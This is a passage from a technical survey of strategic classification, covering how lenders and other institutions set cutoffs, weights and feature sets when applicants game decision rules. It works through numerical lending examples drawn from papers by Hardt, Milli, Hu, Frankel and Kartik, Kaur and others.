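When people respond, d has to describe the decisions they end up with. Zhang and Conitzer show that this d can be far larger or far smaller than the original family's, so a family that is easy to learn from passive data can become impossible to learn. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) find that a learnable family stays learnable if each point has at most k outgoing arrows, though the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly log k.

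Restricting the search to incentive-compatible classifiers can make learning easier. If a person at x can present x′, no such classifier can refuse x and accept x′, so these classifiers cannot label the two points in every possible way. Their VC dimension is therefore at most the size of the largest set of points in which no point can reach another by following arrows. In the savings example this is 1, because a person with the higher of any two balances can always present the lower one. This limit applies even if the lender does not know what form the right rule takes. However, the best incentive-compatible classifier may be less accurate than a rule that people game.

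### The price of ruling gaming out

In the example with references, an incentive-compatible rule that accepts people with one reference must also accept those with none. Its error rate is at least 50%, while the rule that requires two references makes no errors even though every good applicant games it.

*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022) gives a starker example in which each person can raise or lower a whole-number feature by 1. If an incentive-compatible rule accepts even one value, it must also accept the neighboring values, then their neighbors, and so on, so it must accept everyone or no one. Leaving the feature out is then the only way to prevent gaming, as Chen and colleagues argued, but if the feature was the lender's only information, half the decisions may be wrong.

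Lechner and Urner propose a compromise between accuracy and preventing gaming. Their loss function, which measures how bad a rule is, adds 1 for each person whom the rule misclassifies on her original features or who is refused but could get accepted by gaming. A person who meets both conditions still adds only 1.

They illustrate it with four points in a row, where each person can move up one step. To use made-up percentages, suppose 30% of applicants have one reference, 10% have two, 20% have three and 40% have four. Those with three or more would repay, and everyone can invent one extra reference.

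| Rule | Who games | Test error | Post-response error | Lechner and Urner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require three references | The 10% with two | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Require four references | The 20% with three | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Accept everyone | Nobody | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Accepting everyone is the most accurate incentive-compatible rule here, and it gets 40% of decisions wrong. A lender that cares only about its final decisions would require four references. Under the loss function, requiring three gives a lower loss, since it lets in some defaulters but spares a larger number of reliable applicants from inventing a reference. If 20% had two references and 10% had three, requiring four would give the lower loss.

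Treating a reliable applicant who has to game as equal to a wrong decision is a value judgment, and a lender might reasonably weigh the two differently. The approach tolerates some mistakes about what people can do. Lechner and Urner show that a rule's true loss is at most the sum of three quantities: its ordinary error, the share of people who have a reason to game according to the lender's arrows, and a penalty for wrong arrows. Under each rule in the family being considered, the lender's arrows and the true ones may disagree about whether some people have a reason to game. The penalty is the largest share of people for whom they disagree under any one rule.

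## Accurate decisions despite gaming, and who pays for them

As the example with invented references showed, a lender can make accurate decisions about people who have gamed its rule. If it knows how far applicants will go to pass, it can set a standard that only the reliable ones find worth reaching. This works fully only when everyone can game equally well, and even then the reliable applicants bear the burden of reaching that standard.

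### Moving the cutoff

Suppose a lender uses one manipulable feature. People whose feature is 0 or more would repay, and the rest would not. Raising the feature costs 1 per unit and acceptance is worth 2, so a refused applicant games the feature if she is at most 2 units short of the cutoff.

If the lender publishes the true cutoff of 0, everyone from −2 upwards gets a loan. If it publishes a cutoff of 2, reaching it is just worthwhile for an applicant at 0 and not worthwhile for anyone below 0. The lender then accepts exactly the people who would repay, even though everyone between 0 and 2 has gamed the rule.

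The table shows the results for applicants whose features are spread evenly from −5 to 5. The last column gives the average cost of passing for applicants who would repay, including any who would find that cost too high.

| Published cutoff | Who games | Test error | Post-response error | Average cost of passing for people who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
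| 2 | 0 to 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 30% | 10% | 0.9 |

A fifth of the applicants game under each of these cutoffs, and their total spending is the same. Moving the cutoff changes only which applicants game. At 0 they are all people who would default, and at 2 they are all people who would repay.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) uses the same kind of cost and points out that a lender can only lose by publishing a cutoff below the true one.

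Raising the cutoff also corrects for gaming under the linear rules that Chen and colleagues study, provided that every feature people can change is manipulable. In their model, a person changes her features to pass if her shortfall is at most 2√Ω. A lender that raises its cutoff by 2√Ω therefore accepts exactly the people who would have passed the old cutoff without gaming. If the only feature people can change has weight 1 and s = 5, the cutoff has to rise by 2√5, or about 4.47.

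Chen and colleagues are right that leaving the feature out is the only sure way to prevent gaming, but a lender that cares only about accuracy doesn't need to prevent it. The lender does need to know how hard the feature is to game, and it must be equally hard for everyone. There must also be room to raise the cutoff. Letter case has only two values, so once every customer of the German shop types in capitals, the shop can't raise its cutoff any further.

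### Which costs allow it

Hardt and colleagues extend the idea to any number of features under what they call separable costs. In the simplest version every set of features has a price, and a person who moves from x to y pays the difference:

cost = max{0, price(y) − price(x)}.

Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to select students, since that number predicts how well students do. Parents who own 50 books and want to show 100 pay for 50 more. (The general version allows one function for the starting point and another for the destination.)

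Under these costs, an applicant can pass if the least costly set of features the rule accepts costs less than 2 more than her own. Only that minimum cost matters, because everyone who games aims for it. The lender therefore loses nothing by accepting everyone whose features cost at least some threshold t, and the applicants who end up accepted are those whose original features cost more than t − 2.

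To find the best t, the lender tries a range of values and counts, for each one, how many past applicants a cutoff of t − 2 on their original features would have misjudged. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this method comes as close as the lender likes to the best result any rule could achieve. It also runs quickly, even when the true rule is too complicated to learn efficiently. Applicants with equally expensive features can all change to the same new features, so no published rule could have told them apart.

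The best achievable result may still be poor. It was perfect in the one-feature case because the quantity people had to pay for also determined repayment. If books and grades both had a price but only grades mattered, the school could select only on their combined price, because a family could swap one for the other at no cost, though real features can seldom be swapped so freely.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard even if the lender knows the right answer for every person. The problem remains NP-hard when the cost behaves like a distance, meaning it is the same in both directions and a detour never reduces it. Their proof shows that a fast method for finding such a rule would also give a fast method for 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. "Nearly optimal" here means within a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so the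 theorem does not rule out a fast method that stays within, for instance, one percentage point of the best.

Some cost functions fall between the two results. They combine several price lists, and each person uses whichever gives her the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues adapt their method to these functions, but its running time grows steeply with the number of lists. Any cost function on a finite set of points can be written this way, though it may take as many lists as the square of the number of points.

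### Subtracting the shift from a prediction

Some rules set an amount, such as a credit limit, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Every extra point of score then brings a benefit, so people have a reason to game wherever they start. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, study this case with a linear rule and costs that are quadratic in the change d. Each person maximizes

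wᵀ(x + d) + b − ½dᵀHd,

where b is the intercept, the constant that earlier sections called the starting value, and H is a matrix of costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives d = H⁻¹w. The person's own features x have dropped out, so everyone makes the same change and everyone's score rises by wᵀH⁻¹w. If the lender knows H, it can subtract that amount from the intercept. Its predictions are then exactly what they would have been without gaming, with every feature kept at full weight.

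Suppose two features have weights 1 and 0.5, and H is diagonal with entries 1 and ¼. Every applicant raises the first feature by 1 and the second by 2, which adds 2 points to the score, and the lender subtracts 2. The applicants would all be better off if none of them could game, because each spends 1 on gaming and gains nothing. But any applicant who refused to game would score 2 points below what she deserved.

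Ordinary fitting methods do not make this correction, because they fit the intercept to data that nobody has gamed. Kaur and colleagues show that neither choosing features nor ridge regularization, which shrinks the weights towards zero, can fully replace the correction.

### When some people game more than others

Now suppose people differ in their ability to game. The outcome equals a single feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, so the best weight on ungamed data is 1. A person responds to a weight w by raising her feature by k times w. A random half of the people have k = 0 and cannot game, and the other half have k = 2.

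The average person raises her feature by w, which adds w² to her score. The lender subtracts w². What remains of its error for a given person is

(w − 1)x + (k − 1)w².

Since k − 1 is either −1 or 1 and is independent of x, the average squared error is (w − 1)² + w⁴. The first term comes from giving real differences between people too little weight, and the second from the differences in gaming that the subtraction cannot remove.

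| Weight | Error from underweighting x | Error from unequal gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At full weight, using the feature helps the lender no more than dropping it. A person who presents a 2 may have a true value of 2 and be unable to game, or may have a true value of 0 and have added 2. The correction puts everyone who cannot game 1 point too low and leaves everyone else 1 point too high. At a weight of 0.59, the best available, these errors shrink to about a third of a point.

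Reducing the weight helps so much because people game less when the feature earns them less, and whatever they still add also counts for less. When the weight is near zero, the gaming term is tiny, but adding a little weight brings a real gain in accuracy, so in this example the lender should always give the feature some weight.

As the stakes rise in such cases, people's actions reveal more about how well they can game and less about what they would have done otherwise (Frankel and Kartik, 2019, *Muddled Information*). In the example, true differences in x account for 80% of the variance in the presented feature when the weight is 0.5, but only 50% when the weight is 1.

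Frankel and Kartik also show that one user of the data can harm another. If a second lender adopts the same score, each point is worth more and people game harder. Suppose the stakes double, so that k is 0 or 4. The first lender's best weight then drops from 0.59 to 0.42, and its lowest possible error rises from 0.29 to 0.46.

Ball (2019) shows in *Scoring Strategic Agents* that people can differ in how well they game each feature without any loss of accuracy, as long as gaming adds the same total to everyone's score. If one person is good at hiding debts and another at inflating savings, but both gain 2 points, the lender can subtract 2 from each score.

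### The temptation to use the data fully

The example with k = 0 or 2 is a special case of the model that Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyze in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. They study what happens when a lender keeps refitting its rule to the latest data.

Such a lender would start with the full weight of 1 and find after a year that the best weight on its new data was 0.5. It would publish 0.5, people would game less, and the next fit would give 0.8. The next two fits would give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight would eventually settle at about 0.68. This is the fixed point, where the published weight is also the best one for the data it produces, so refitting the model would not change it.

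Even so, a weight of 0.59 does better. Frankel and Kartik explain that the weight at the fixed point already fits the data as well as it can, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. The same cut reduces gaming, and the gain from better data is large by comparison. They prove that the best weight is above zero and below every positive fixed point, whether or not gaming ability is correlated with the quality the lender wants to predict.

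The lender will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once people have responded to that weight, a new regression would give 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reduce the lender's error from 0.29 to 0.26 as long as nobody noticed. Once people noticed and adjusted, the error would rise to 0.37, and further refitting would bring the weight down to 0.68. The lender does best if it can commit to 0.59 despite the new regression, because applicants who expect it to switch will game as if it already had.

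Competition makes it harder to underuse data. A single bank that underused credit data would lose out to rivals that used them fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to reach the fixed point. They expect the same of colleges that use admission tests, and suggest that a government might step in. A dominant search engine can underuse data more easily, because websites adjust to its ranking rule in particular.

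There are exceptions. If the lender also values gaming ability itself, as a college might if skill at preparing for tests helps students later, it may do better with a weight above the fixed point. And when people with worse true values are better at gaming, the best weight can exceed 1, because gaming shrinks the differences between people's features and the lender has to compensate by magnifying them.

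Ball examines whether a separate scoring firm could supply the missing commitment. A credit-scoring firm like FICO publishes the weights and gives the bank only the total score. The bank doesn't see the individual features, so it can't put more weight on one that the firm has underweighted. But if the firm underweighted every feature, the bank could scale up the whole score. The firm therefore underweights some features and overweights others, so that the bank has no reason to adjust the total. This is impossible with a single feature and a linear score, because the bank can work out the feature from the score.

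In Ball's running example, two features measure a person's quality equally well, but gaming ability varies twice as much on the second. Solving the equations for that case gives the following.

| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank sees both features | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Bank sees only the best score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Bank commits to its own rule | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

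A lender gains almost nothing from commitment here, compared with about 9% in the one-feature example. However, Frankel and Kartik find extreme cases in which the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while a committed lender is almost perfect. The theorems show which way a lender should move its weights, but the lender would need to measure how people game to know whether the move was worth much.

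### What reliable applicants spend

When a lender raises its cutoff to offset gaming, people who already deserved acceptance have to pay for it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden as the average amount these people would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to spend it. The last column of the first table above uses the same measure. When the cutoff rose from 0 to 2 in that table, the lender's error fell from 20% to zero and the social burden rose from 0 to 0.4. An applicant at exactly 0 would have to spend 2 on an acceptance worth 2, so she would gain nothing from the loan, even though she would have repaid it.

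Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict holds generally if it costs more to look more likely to repay and nothing to look less likely. Any rule is then equivalent to a cutoff on the probability of repayment. As the cutoff rises from the level that would be best without gaming, accuracy improves up to a point and then declines. The social burden never falls, and every gain in accuracy adds to it. The cutoff the lender prefers is therefore the most burdensome one in the range worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that a sensible choice will usually lie between that cutoff and the one that would be best without gaming.

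Hu and colleagues question the assumption because it implies that people can freely trade one feature for another, whereas a student cannot raise an SAT score by accepting a worse extracurricular record.

The conflict also depends on how the lender responds to gaming. Raising a cutoff moves the cost of gaming onto reliable applicants, but underweighting a feature reduces gaming itself. In the example with k = 0 or 2, if the response comes from quadratic costs, the average person spends w²/2 on gaming. This is 0.5 at full weight, 0.23 at the fixed point and 0.17 at the most accurate weight, 0.59. Lowering the weight to 0.59 therefore improves accuracy and reduces spending. Lowering it further still reduces spending but makes decisions less accurate. Frankel and Kartik note that a government that cares about its citizens' costs should set the weight lower than accuracy alone would suggest.

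### Two groups under one cutoff

The lender again uses a single feature with a true cutoff of 0, but now half of the applicants can raise the feature at a cost of 0.5 per unit, while the cost for the other half is still 1. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to anything that makes it easier to respond, such as money or access to test preparation, and they assume that the lender has to publish one rule for everybody.

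The first group will now climb up to 4 units and the second only 2. A cutoff of 2 is right for the second group but wrongly accepts everyone in the first who starts between −2 and 0. Raising the cutoff to 4 corrects this but wrongly refuses everyone in the second group who starts between 0 and 2. With features again ranging evenly from −5 to 5 in both groups, any cutoff from 2 to 4 gets 10% of decisions wrong. The lender can only choose how to split these errors between wrongly accepting people in the first group and wrongly refusing people in the second.

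The lender's choice of cutoff depends on which mistake costs it more. For the German shop, where one unpaid order wipes out the profit on nine paid ones, the best cutoff would be 4. The shop would then refuse two fifths of the reliable applicants in the second group and misjudge nobody in the first. Hu and colleagues show that such mistakes follow whenever one group's costs of gaming are higher, even if the lender knows both groups' costs exactly. Hardt and colleagues' favorable result does not apply here because it relies on everyone facing the same costs.

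The burden on reliable people is also unequal. At a cutoff of 2 it averages 0.2 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, and at a cutoff of 4 it averages 0.8 and 1.6. Milli and colleagues prove a version of this pattern, in which the gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

Helping the disadvantaged group to game can make matters worse. Suppose the institution is a charity that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful acceptances, so it starts with a cutoff of 2. It then subsidizes the second group, whose cost falls to 0.5 per unit. Both groups can now move up 4 units, so the charity adopts a cutoff of 4, which makes every decision correct.

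Despite the subsidy, a person in the second group at 1 now pays 1.5 to pass instead of 1, and someone at 3 pays 0.5 instead of nothing. In the first group, some people pay more and others are no longer accepted. Nobody in either group is better off, and only the charity's accuracy has improved. Hu and colleagues found that such cases exist in their model, and that in many of them everyone would have preferred a world without gaming.

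Chen and colleagues' fourth proposition compares the cost of passing for two people with identical features. Improvement costs them the same, but gaming costs one of them more. If the rule gives any weight to a manipulable feature, that person has a higher cost for the same decision, because her Ω is smaller and each point of score costs her more.

The earlier person starts at −2, and the classifier puts a weight of 1 on both an improvable and a manipulable feature. If her gaming has s = 5, her cost of passing is 0.82. For someone at the same score whose gaming is as costly as improvement (s = 1), it is 1.41. The first person would try to pass from as low as −4.90, whereas the second would give up below −2.83.

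Dropping the manipulable feature makes the two people's costs equal, but if the cutoff stays the same, it does so by raising both to 2. The increase is smaller for the person who was worse at gaming.

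## Choosing which features to keep and how much weight to give them

A lender that knows how easily people can game its features can subtract the resulting rise in scores and leave every weight unchanged. Many institutions can't make that correction, or would struggle to defend it. Kaur and colleagues have in mind public formulas that are written into regulations and change gradually, such as the one that sets what the American government pays private Medicare insurers. The people who run such formulas can usually respond to gaming either by dropping a feature or by keeping it and shrinking the weights with ridge regularization.

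The proposition by Chen and colleagues suggests dropping every manipulable feature. In an earlier version of their paper, Kaur and colleagues looked for conditions on manipulation costs under which dropping such features makes predictions more accurate. The full analysis shows that whether dropping them helps also depends on what else the lender knows about each person and how unequal the manipulation costs of the remaining features are.

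### The error that gaming adds

As in the last section's model of rules that set an amount, everyone changes their features by Kw, where w is the vector of weights and K is the inverse of the cost matrix H. This raises everyone's score by wᵀKw. When the cost of changing one feature does not depend on changes to the others, K is diagonal. Its entry k for each feature measures how easy that feature is to game, and people change the feature by k times its weight.

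Suppose the lender measures features and outcomes from their averages, and let w* be the weights that predict best on ungamed data. The mean squared error after people respond is

(w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*) + (b + wᵀKw)² + σ².

The first term is the accuracy lost by moving away from the best-fitting weights. In it, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The second term comes from the rise in scores, minus the amount the intercept b removes. The last term is noise that no linear rule can predict, and the figures below exclude it.

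Ridge regularization minimizes the squared error on ungamed data plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With a single feature of variance 1, it shrinks the weight from w* to w*/(1 + λ). The intercept stays at zero because the ungamed data average to zero, so the lender can reduce the rise in scores only by reducing the weights.

### A limit on what dropping and shrinking can do

No choice of features and penalty can achieve a lower error than the best rule with an intercept of zero. Kaur and colleagues use that rule's error as a lower bound and show that it exceeds the error of a perfectly corrected rule by at most (w*ᵀKw*)², the squared rise in scores under the original weights.

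For one feature with w* = 1 and k = 1, the error is (w − 1)² + w⁴, which reaches its minimum of 0.29 at a weight of 0.59. Ridge reaches this minimum with a penalty of 0.70, but a corrected rule would have no error. If k were 0.1, the gap between the two errors would be at most 0.01, and the lender would have little reason to want the correction.

The same expression appeared in the last section, where the w⁴ term came from unequal gaming ability. Here the term comes from a shift that the lender could remove if it were free to change the intercept.

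### What dropping a feature saves and what it loses

Dropping a feature loses whatever it told the lender that the remaining features cannot. If the lender drops one feature with variance 1 and weight w₁*, the loss is w₁*²(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's variance that the others predict. For a whole group R of dropped features and a group A of kept ones, the loss is

w*_Rᵀ(Σ_RR − Σ_RA Σ_AA⁻¹ Σ_AR)w*_R.

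The saving is a reduction in what Kaur and colleagues call the strategic burden. Because people will respond, the lender has to compromise between weights that fit well and weights that invite little gaming. The burden of a set of features is the cost of the best such compromise:

burden = the minimum over w of (w − w_fit)ᵀΣ(w − w_fit) + (wᵀKw)²,

with everything restricted to the features in the set, and w_fit the weights that fit best when the lender uses only those features. The saving is the burden of the full set minus that of the smaller one. It can be negative, because dropping a feature that is hard to game may move its weight onto a correlated one that is easy to game.

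If the lender could choose each weight separately, the saving from dropping a feature would never exceed the loss. Dropping a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which the lender could already have chosen. Dropping can therefore help only when the lender can't set each weight separately.

### One penalty for features with unequal costs

A lender who could set each weight separately would sharply reduce the weight on an easily gamed feature and barely change the others. An ordinary ridge penalty treats all weights alike, regardless of how easy each feature is to game. When some of the kept features are easier to game than others, any single penalty is too weak for the easily gamed ones and too strong for the rest.

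Suppose the lender has two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 and a best weight of 1, and nobody can change the second. The table gives the error for different values of k on the first feature. The two ridge columns use the best penalty in each case.

| Ease of gaming the first feature | Weights chosen separately | Ridge on both features | First feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1 |
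| 2 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1 |

At k = 4, dropping the first feature adds 1 to the error and removes 0.62, so the error is 0.38 higher than with separate weights. Ridge on both features has an error 0.47 higher than with separate weights, because it unnecessarily cuts the second feature's weight to 0.34. Dropping the first feature avoids that cut, so it gives a slightly lower error than ridge on both. It becomes the better of the two at a k of about 3.3. With separate weights, the lender would keep the first feature in every row, although at k = 8 its weight would be only 0.19.

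Putting the three quantities together gives the upper bound that Kaur and colleagues prove. With the best penalty, the error of ridge on a given set of features exceeds that of the best zero-intercept rule by at most

loss − saving + Cδ².

The last term limits the harm from using one penalty. For uncorrelated features with variance 1 and costs that do not interact, δ is half the difference between the largest and smallest ease in the set. In general it is

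δ = the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of ‖Σ^(−1/2)(K − γI)Σ^(−1/2)‖,

which measures how far K is from giving every feature the same ease γ. C is a constant that grows steeply with the weights and with the ease of gaming.

The bound is much better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. In the two-feature example with k = 0.1, Cδ² is about five times the true harm from using one penalty. With k = 4, Cδ² is about 395,000, while the true harm is 0.47. A lender choosing between feature sets should calculate the errors directly, which is easy once it has estimates of Σ, K and w*.

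### Choosing the features and the penalty together

Kaur and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four features. The first predicts best and is by far the easiest to game, with a weight of 1.6 and an ease of 8. The second has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, a weight of 1.2 and an ease of 1.5. The other two have weights of 1 and 0.7 and are harder still to game. These are the errors calculated from their numbers for a few of the sixteen possible feature sets.

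| Features kept | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 561 | 7.8 |
| Second, third and fourth | 133 | 6.5 |
| Fourth only | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| None | 11.2 | 11.2 |

A lender that chose its features first, using ordinary unpenalized fits, would keep only the fourth. Adding a penalty afterwards would reduce its error to 9.4. If it chose the features and the penalty together, it would keep three features and its error would be 6.5, close to the 6.0 possible with separate weights. The penalty makes the second and third features safe enough to use, so a lender that ignores the penalty when selecting features drops too many.

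The same thing happened in 30 artificial populations that Kaur and colleagues generated, each with 18 features, of which the lender could keep at most five. The best feature set without a penalty had a median error 34% higher than the best combination of feature set and penalty, and 82% higher in the worst case.

With 18 features and a limit of five, there are about 12,600 possible sets, so trying them all is feasible, but it soon becomes impossible as features are added. Kaur and colleagues propose a method that first gives each feature a degree of inclusion between 0 and 1 and keeps the features with the highest values. It then adds, drops or swaps single features as long as that lowers the error. The method found the best available combination in all 30 populations, compared with 18 when it stopped before the swaps.

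### Keeping features that are equally easy to game

One penalty does no harm at all when every kept feature is equally easy to game. Setting the derivative of the zero-intercept error to zero shows that the best separately chosen weights satisfy

(Σ + 2qK)w = Σw*, where q = wᵀKw.

Ridge weights satisfy

(Σ + λI)w = Σw*.

If every feature has the same ease k, then K = kI, and the two equations are identical when λ = 2qk. The lender can then do as well by setting one penalty as by choosing each weight directly. A larger k requires a stronger penalty, but however large k is, the lender has no reason to drop any feature.

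In practice, a rule will use easily gamed features alongside others. Another example from Kaur and colleagues has four uncorrelated features. Two are easily gamed and have weights of 1.2 each, while the other two have weights of 1 and 0.9 and an ease of 0.6 each. If the first two are equally easy to game, solving for the best choice shows that the lender should keep both until their ease reaches about 4.5, more than seven times that of the others, and drop both beyond that. At that point, the penalty has cut all four weights to about a fifth of their original size.

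This changes when one feature in the pair is easier to game than the other. If their average ease of gaming is 3, the lender should keep both while they are fairly similar, but drop the easier one once it is about twice as easy to game as the other. Kaur and colleagues suggest that an institution legally required to keep a feature could use audits to make it about as hard to game as the rest, so that one penalty suits them all.

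People still game the features the lender keeps, as the proposition by Chen and colleagues implies, but the lender's predictions would be worse without those features.

### Replacing a feature with one that is harder to game

A lender has the strongest case for dropping a feature when another feature carries nearly the same information and is harder to game. The R² between the two features is then close to 1, so the lender loses little by dropping the first.

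Suppose the outcome depends on one feature, with a weight of 1 and an ease of 2.5. A second feature is correlated with the first and has an ease of 0.5. On ungamed data, a rule that includes both gives the second a weight of zero because it adds no information beyond the first. The rule can still use the second in place of the first, and the table shows how well this works with the best penalty for each set of features.

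| Correlation | Loss from dropping the first feature | Error with both features | Error with the proxy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

At a correlation of 0.9 the two choices perform almost equally well, and above that the proxy alone is better. Kaur and colleagues find the same switch in a four-feature example, where the best set shrinks from four features to three as the proxy becomes more closely correlated with the original and the original becomes easier to game.

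An analyst who ranked features by their weights in an ordinary regression would discard the proxy first, because its weight is zero. The lender would see the proxy's value only when considering whether to remove the feature it can replace.

A ridge penalty can also increase gaming when features are correlated, because it tends to share weight between them and can move weight towards the one that is easier to game. For example, two features might have a correlation of 0.98, weights of 0.1 and 1, and ease of gaming of 10 and 0.5, respectively. A penalty of just 0.01 raises the first weight to 0.25, and gaming then raises everyone's score by 0.97 instead of 0.6. Dropping the first feature instead keeps the rise at 0.6 and barely reduces accuracy.

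### When the lender is unsure how easy gaming is

An intercept correction is perfect when the lender knows K precisely, but few lenders will. Kaur and colleagues therefore compare rules by their worst-case excess error, which is the most a rule's error can exceed σ² across the values of K the lender considers possible.

In their one-feature example, w* = 1 and k lies somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5. The lender corrects for the midpoint by setting b = −1.5 and keeps the full weight. Its excess error is (k − 1.5)², which reaches 1 at either end of the range. Ridge with a penalty of 1 halves the weight and leaves the intercept alone. Its excess error is

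(0.5 − 1)² + (k × 0.5²)²,

which is largest at k = 2.5, where it equals 1/4 + 25/64 = 41/64, or 0.64. Halving the weight divides the rise in scores by four, so a mistake about k matters much less.

The lender can also use both methods together. Kaur and colleagues note that, for a given weight, the best intercept offsets the middle of the range of possible rises. Here that leaves an error of at most (w − 1)² + w⁴, the same expression as before.

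| Rule | Weight | Intercept | Worst-case excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction, full weight | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Ridge, penalty of 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.37 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Smaller weight and intercept correction | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.29 |

Ridge's advantage over the correction also depends on judging rules by their worst case. The correction has the lower error when k is between about 0.95 and 2.25. If all values of k from 0.5 to 2.5 are equally likely, the correction's average excess error is 0.33, compared with 0.41 for ridge. A lender that cares about its average result would therefore prefer the correction, though a public agency that fears a very large mistake might still prefer ridge.

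The second example adds a proxy with a correlation of 0.98 and a known ease of 0.5. If the lender uses only the original feature and corrects the intercept, the worst case is again 1. Ridge regression on both features, with a penalty of 1, gives them weights of 0.34 and 0.32. This lowers the worst case to 0.240 because much of the weight has moved to a feature whose ease the lender knows.

If the lender uses the proxy alone without a penalty, its weight is 0.98. Prediction error adds 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, to the loss, and the rise in scores adds (0.5 × 0.98²)², or 0.23, for a total of 0.270. This total no longer depends on k, but it is higher than the loss from ridge on both features. A penalty of 1/4 reduces the proxy's weight to 0.784. The prediction term rises to 0.078 and the gaming term falls to 0.094, which brings the total to 0.172. Kaur and colleagues take this as evidence that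 selection and shrinking work best together, because selection removes the uncertainty about costs and shrinking limits the gaming that remains.

But an intercept correction would improve on this as well. Once the lender drops the feature with the uncertain cost, it knows exactly how far scores will rise. It can then keep the proxy at its full weight of 0.98 and lower the intercept by 0.48, which reduces the excess error to 0.04. So the example is a good argument for dropping the uncertain feature, but it supports shrinking only if the lender can't change its intercept. Kaur and colleagues leave designing rules that combine these tools to later work.

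### How far the assumptions carry

In the model, a lender doesn't need to drop any features if it knows the costs of gaming and can set the intercept freely. The policy results therefore apply to institutions that lack this knowledge or can't set the intercept freely. A regulator may well be in this position, since it would have to defend deducting points from every score based on an estimate of how much people cheat. A private lender that sets its own formula has less reason to drop features.

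Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that assuming equal gaming costs is a simplification. The last section showed that no intercept can fully correct for gaming when these costs differ between people or organizations, so unequal costs would probably strengthen the case for reducing weights and dropping features. They would also change which features are worth keeping, because a feature that only some people can game does more harm than one that everybody can game equally.

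The game is also played only once, and the lender fits its rule to ungamed data. Suppose instead that the lender publishes the weights w*, waits for people to respond, and then fits an ordinary regression to the new features and the true outcomes. Since everyone has moved by the same amount, the new fit has the same weights and an intercept lower by exactly w*ᵀKw*. One refit would therefore correct for the gaming perfectly, and the lender would not need to estimate K. The lender in the last section could not solve its problem by refitting, because people differed in how well they could game.

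The model treats every change as gaming, even a rise in a borrower's income. A rule chosen this way might drop an improvable feature, or give it less weight, because people change it often. That would discourage the changes a lender would want.

### When more choice of rules makes a lender worse off

In ordinary prediction, an extra feature can't hurt a lender with enough data, since the lender can always give it a weight of zero. In *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, Handina and Mazumdar (2024) find that when people respond to the rule, whether this still holds depends on who moves first.

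In standard strategic classification, the lender moves first and chooses its rule anticipating how people will respond. Having more rules to choose from then never makes the lender worse off, because it could still publish the rule it would have picked from the smaller set, and people would respond to it in the same way.

The lender in the model by Kaur and colleagues also moves first, yet it can gain by dropping features because it takes the response into account only when it picks the features and the penalty. It then sets the weights by fitting to ungamed data.

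Having more rules to choose from can hurt a lender when neither side can commit. The natural outcome in that case is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the lender nor the people could do better by changing their own choice alone. Handina and Mazumdar study games with smooth, convex losses and a single equilibrium, in which people adjust their behavior when the rule changes. They prove that if some other pair of choices would be better for the lender and no worse for the people, the lender could have restricted its own choice of rules in a way that leads to an equilibrium it prefers.

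In the last section, the lender that kept refitting its rule settled at a weight of 0.68, although 0.59 would have served it better. If it could use only rules with weights of at most 0.59, it would stay at 0.59 however often it refitted, just as if it had committed to that weight in advance.

The theorem guarantees that a helpful restriction exists, but it may not involve dropping a feature. In this example, dropping the feature would raise the error to 1. To construct the restriction, the lender also has to know what applicants want. If the lender doesn't know this, Handina and Mazumdar suggest trying each class of rules repeatedly and discarding the classes that do clearly worse. Their guarantee for this method assumes that people also adjust in small steps that improve their own position.

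Using fewer features can be the right restriction when people object to a classifier's use of certain protected features. Suppose some people submit random data if the classifier uses those features, but everyone reports truthfully if it does not. Suppose also that there are two possible outcomes, and that on truthful data the classifier errs 10% of the time with the protected features and 20% without them. It errs half the time on random data, so dropping the protected features makes it more accurate if using them would make more than a quarter of the data random.

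A similar effect appears when people agree to shift their data together before the lender fits its rule. They want to change the rule rather than their own results under it, so they are not gaming in the sense used so far. In an example by Handina and Mazumdar, a lender that adds a curved term to a linear regression has a larger error than one that keeps the rule linear.

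## What makes a feature manipulable: causes and verification

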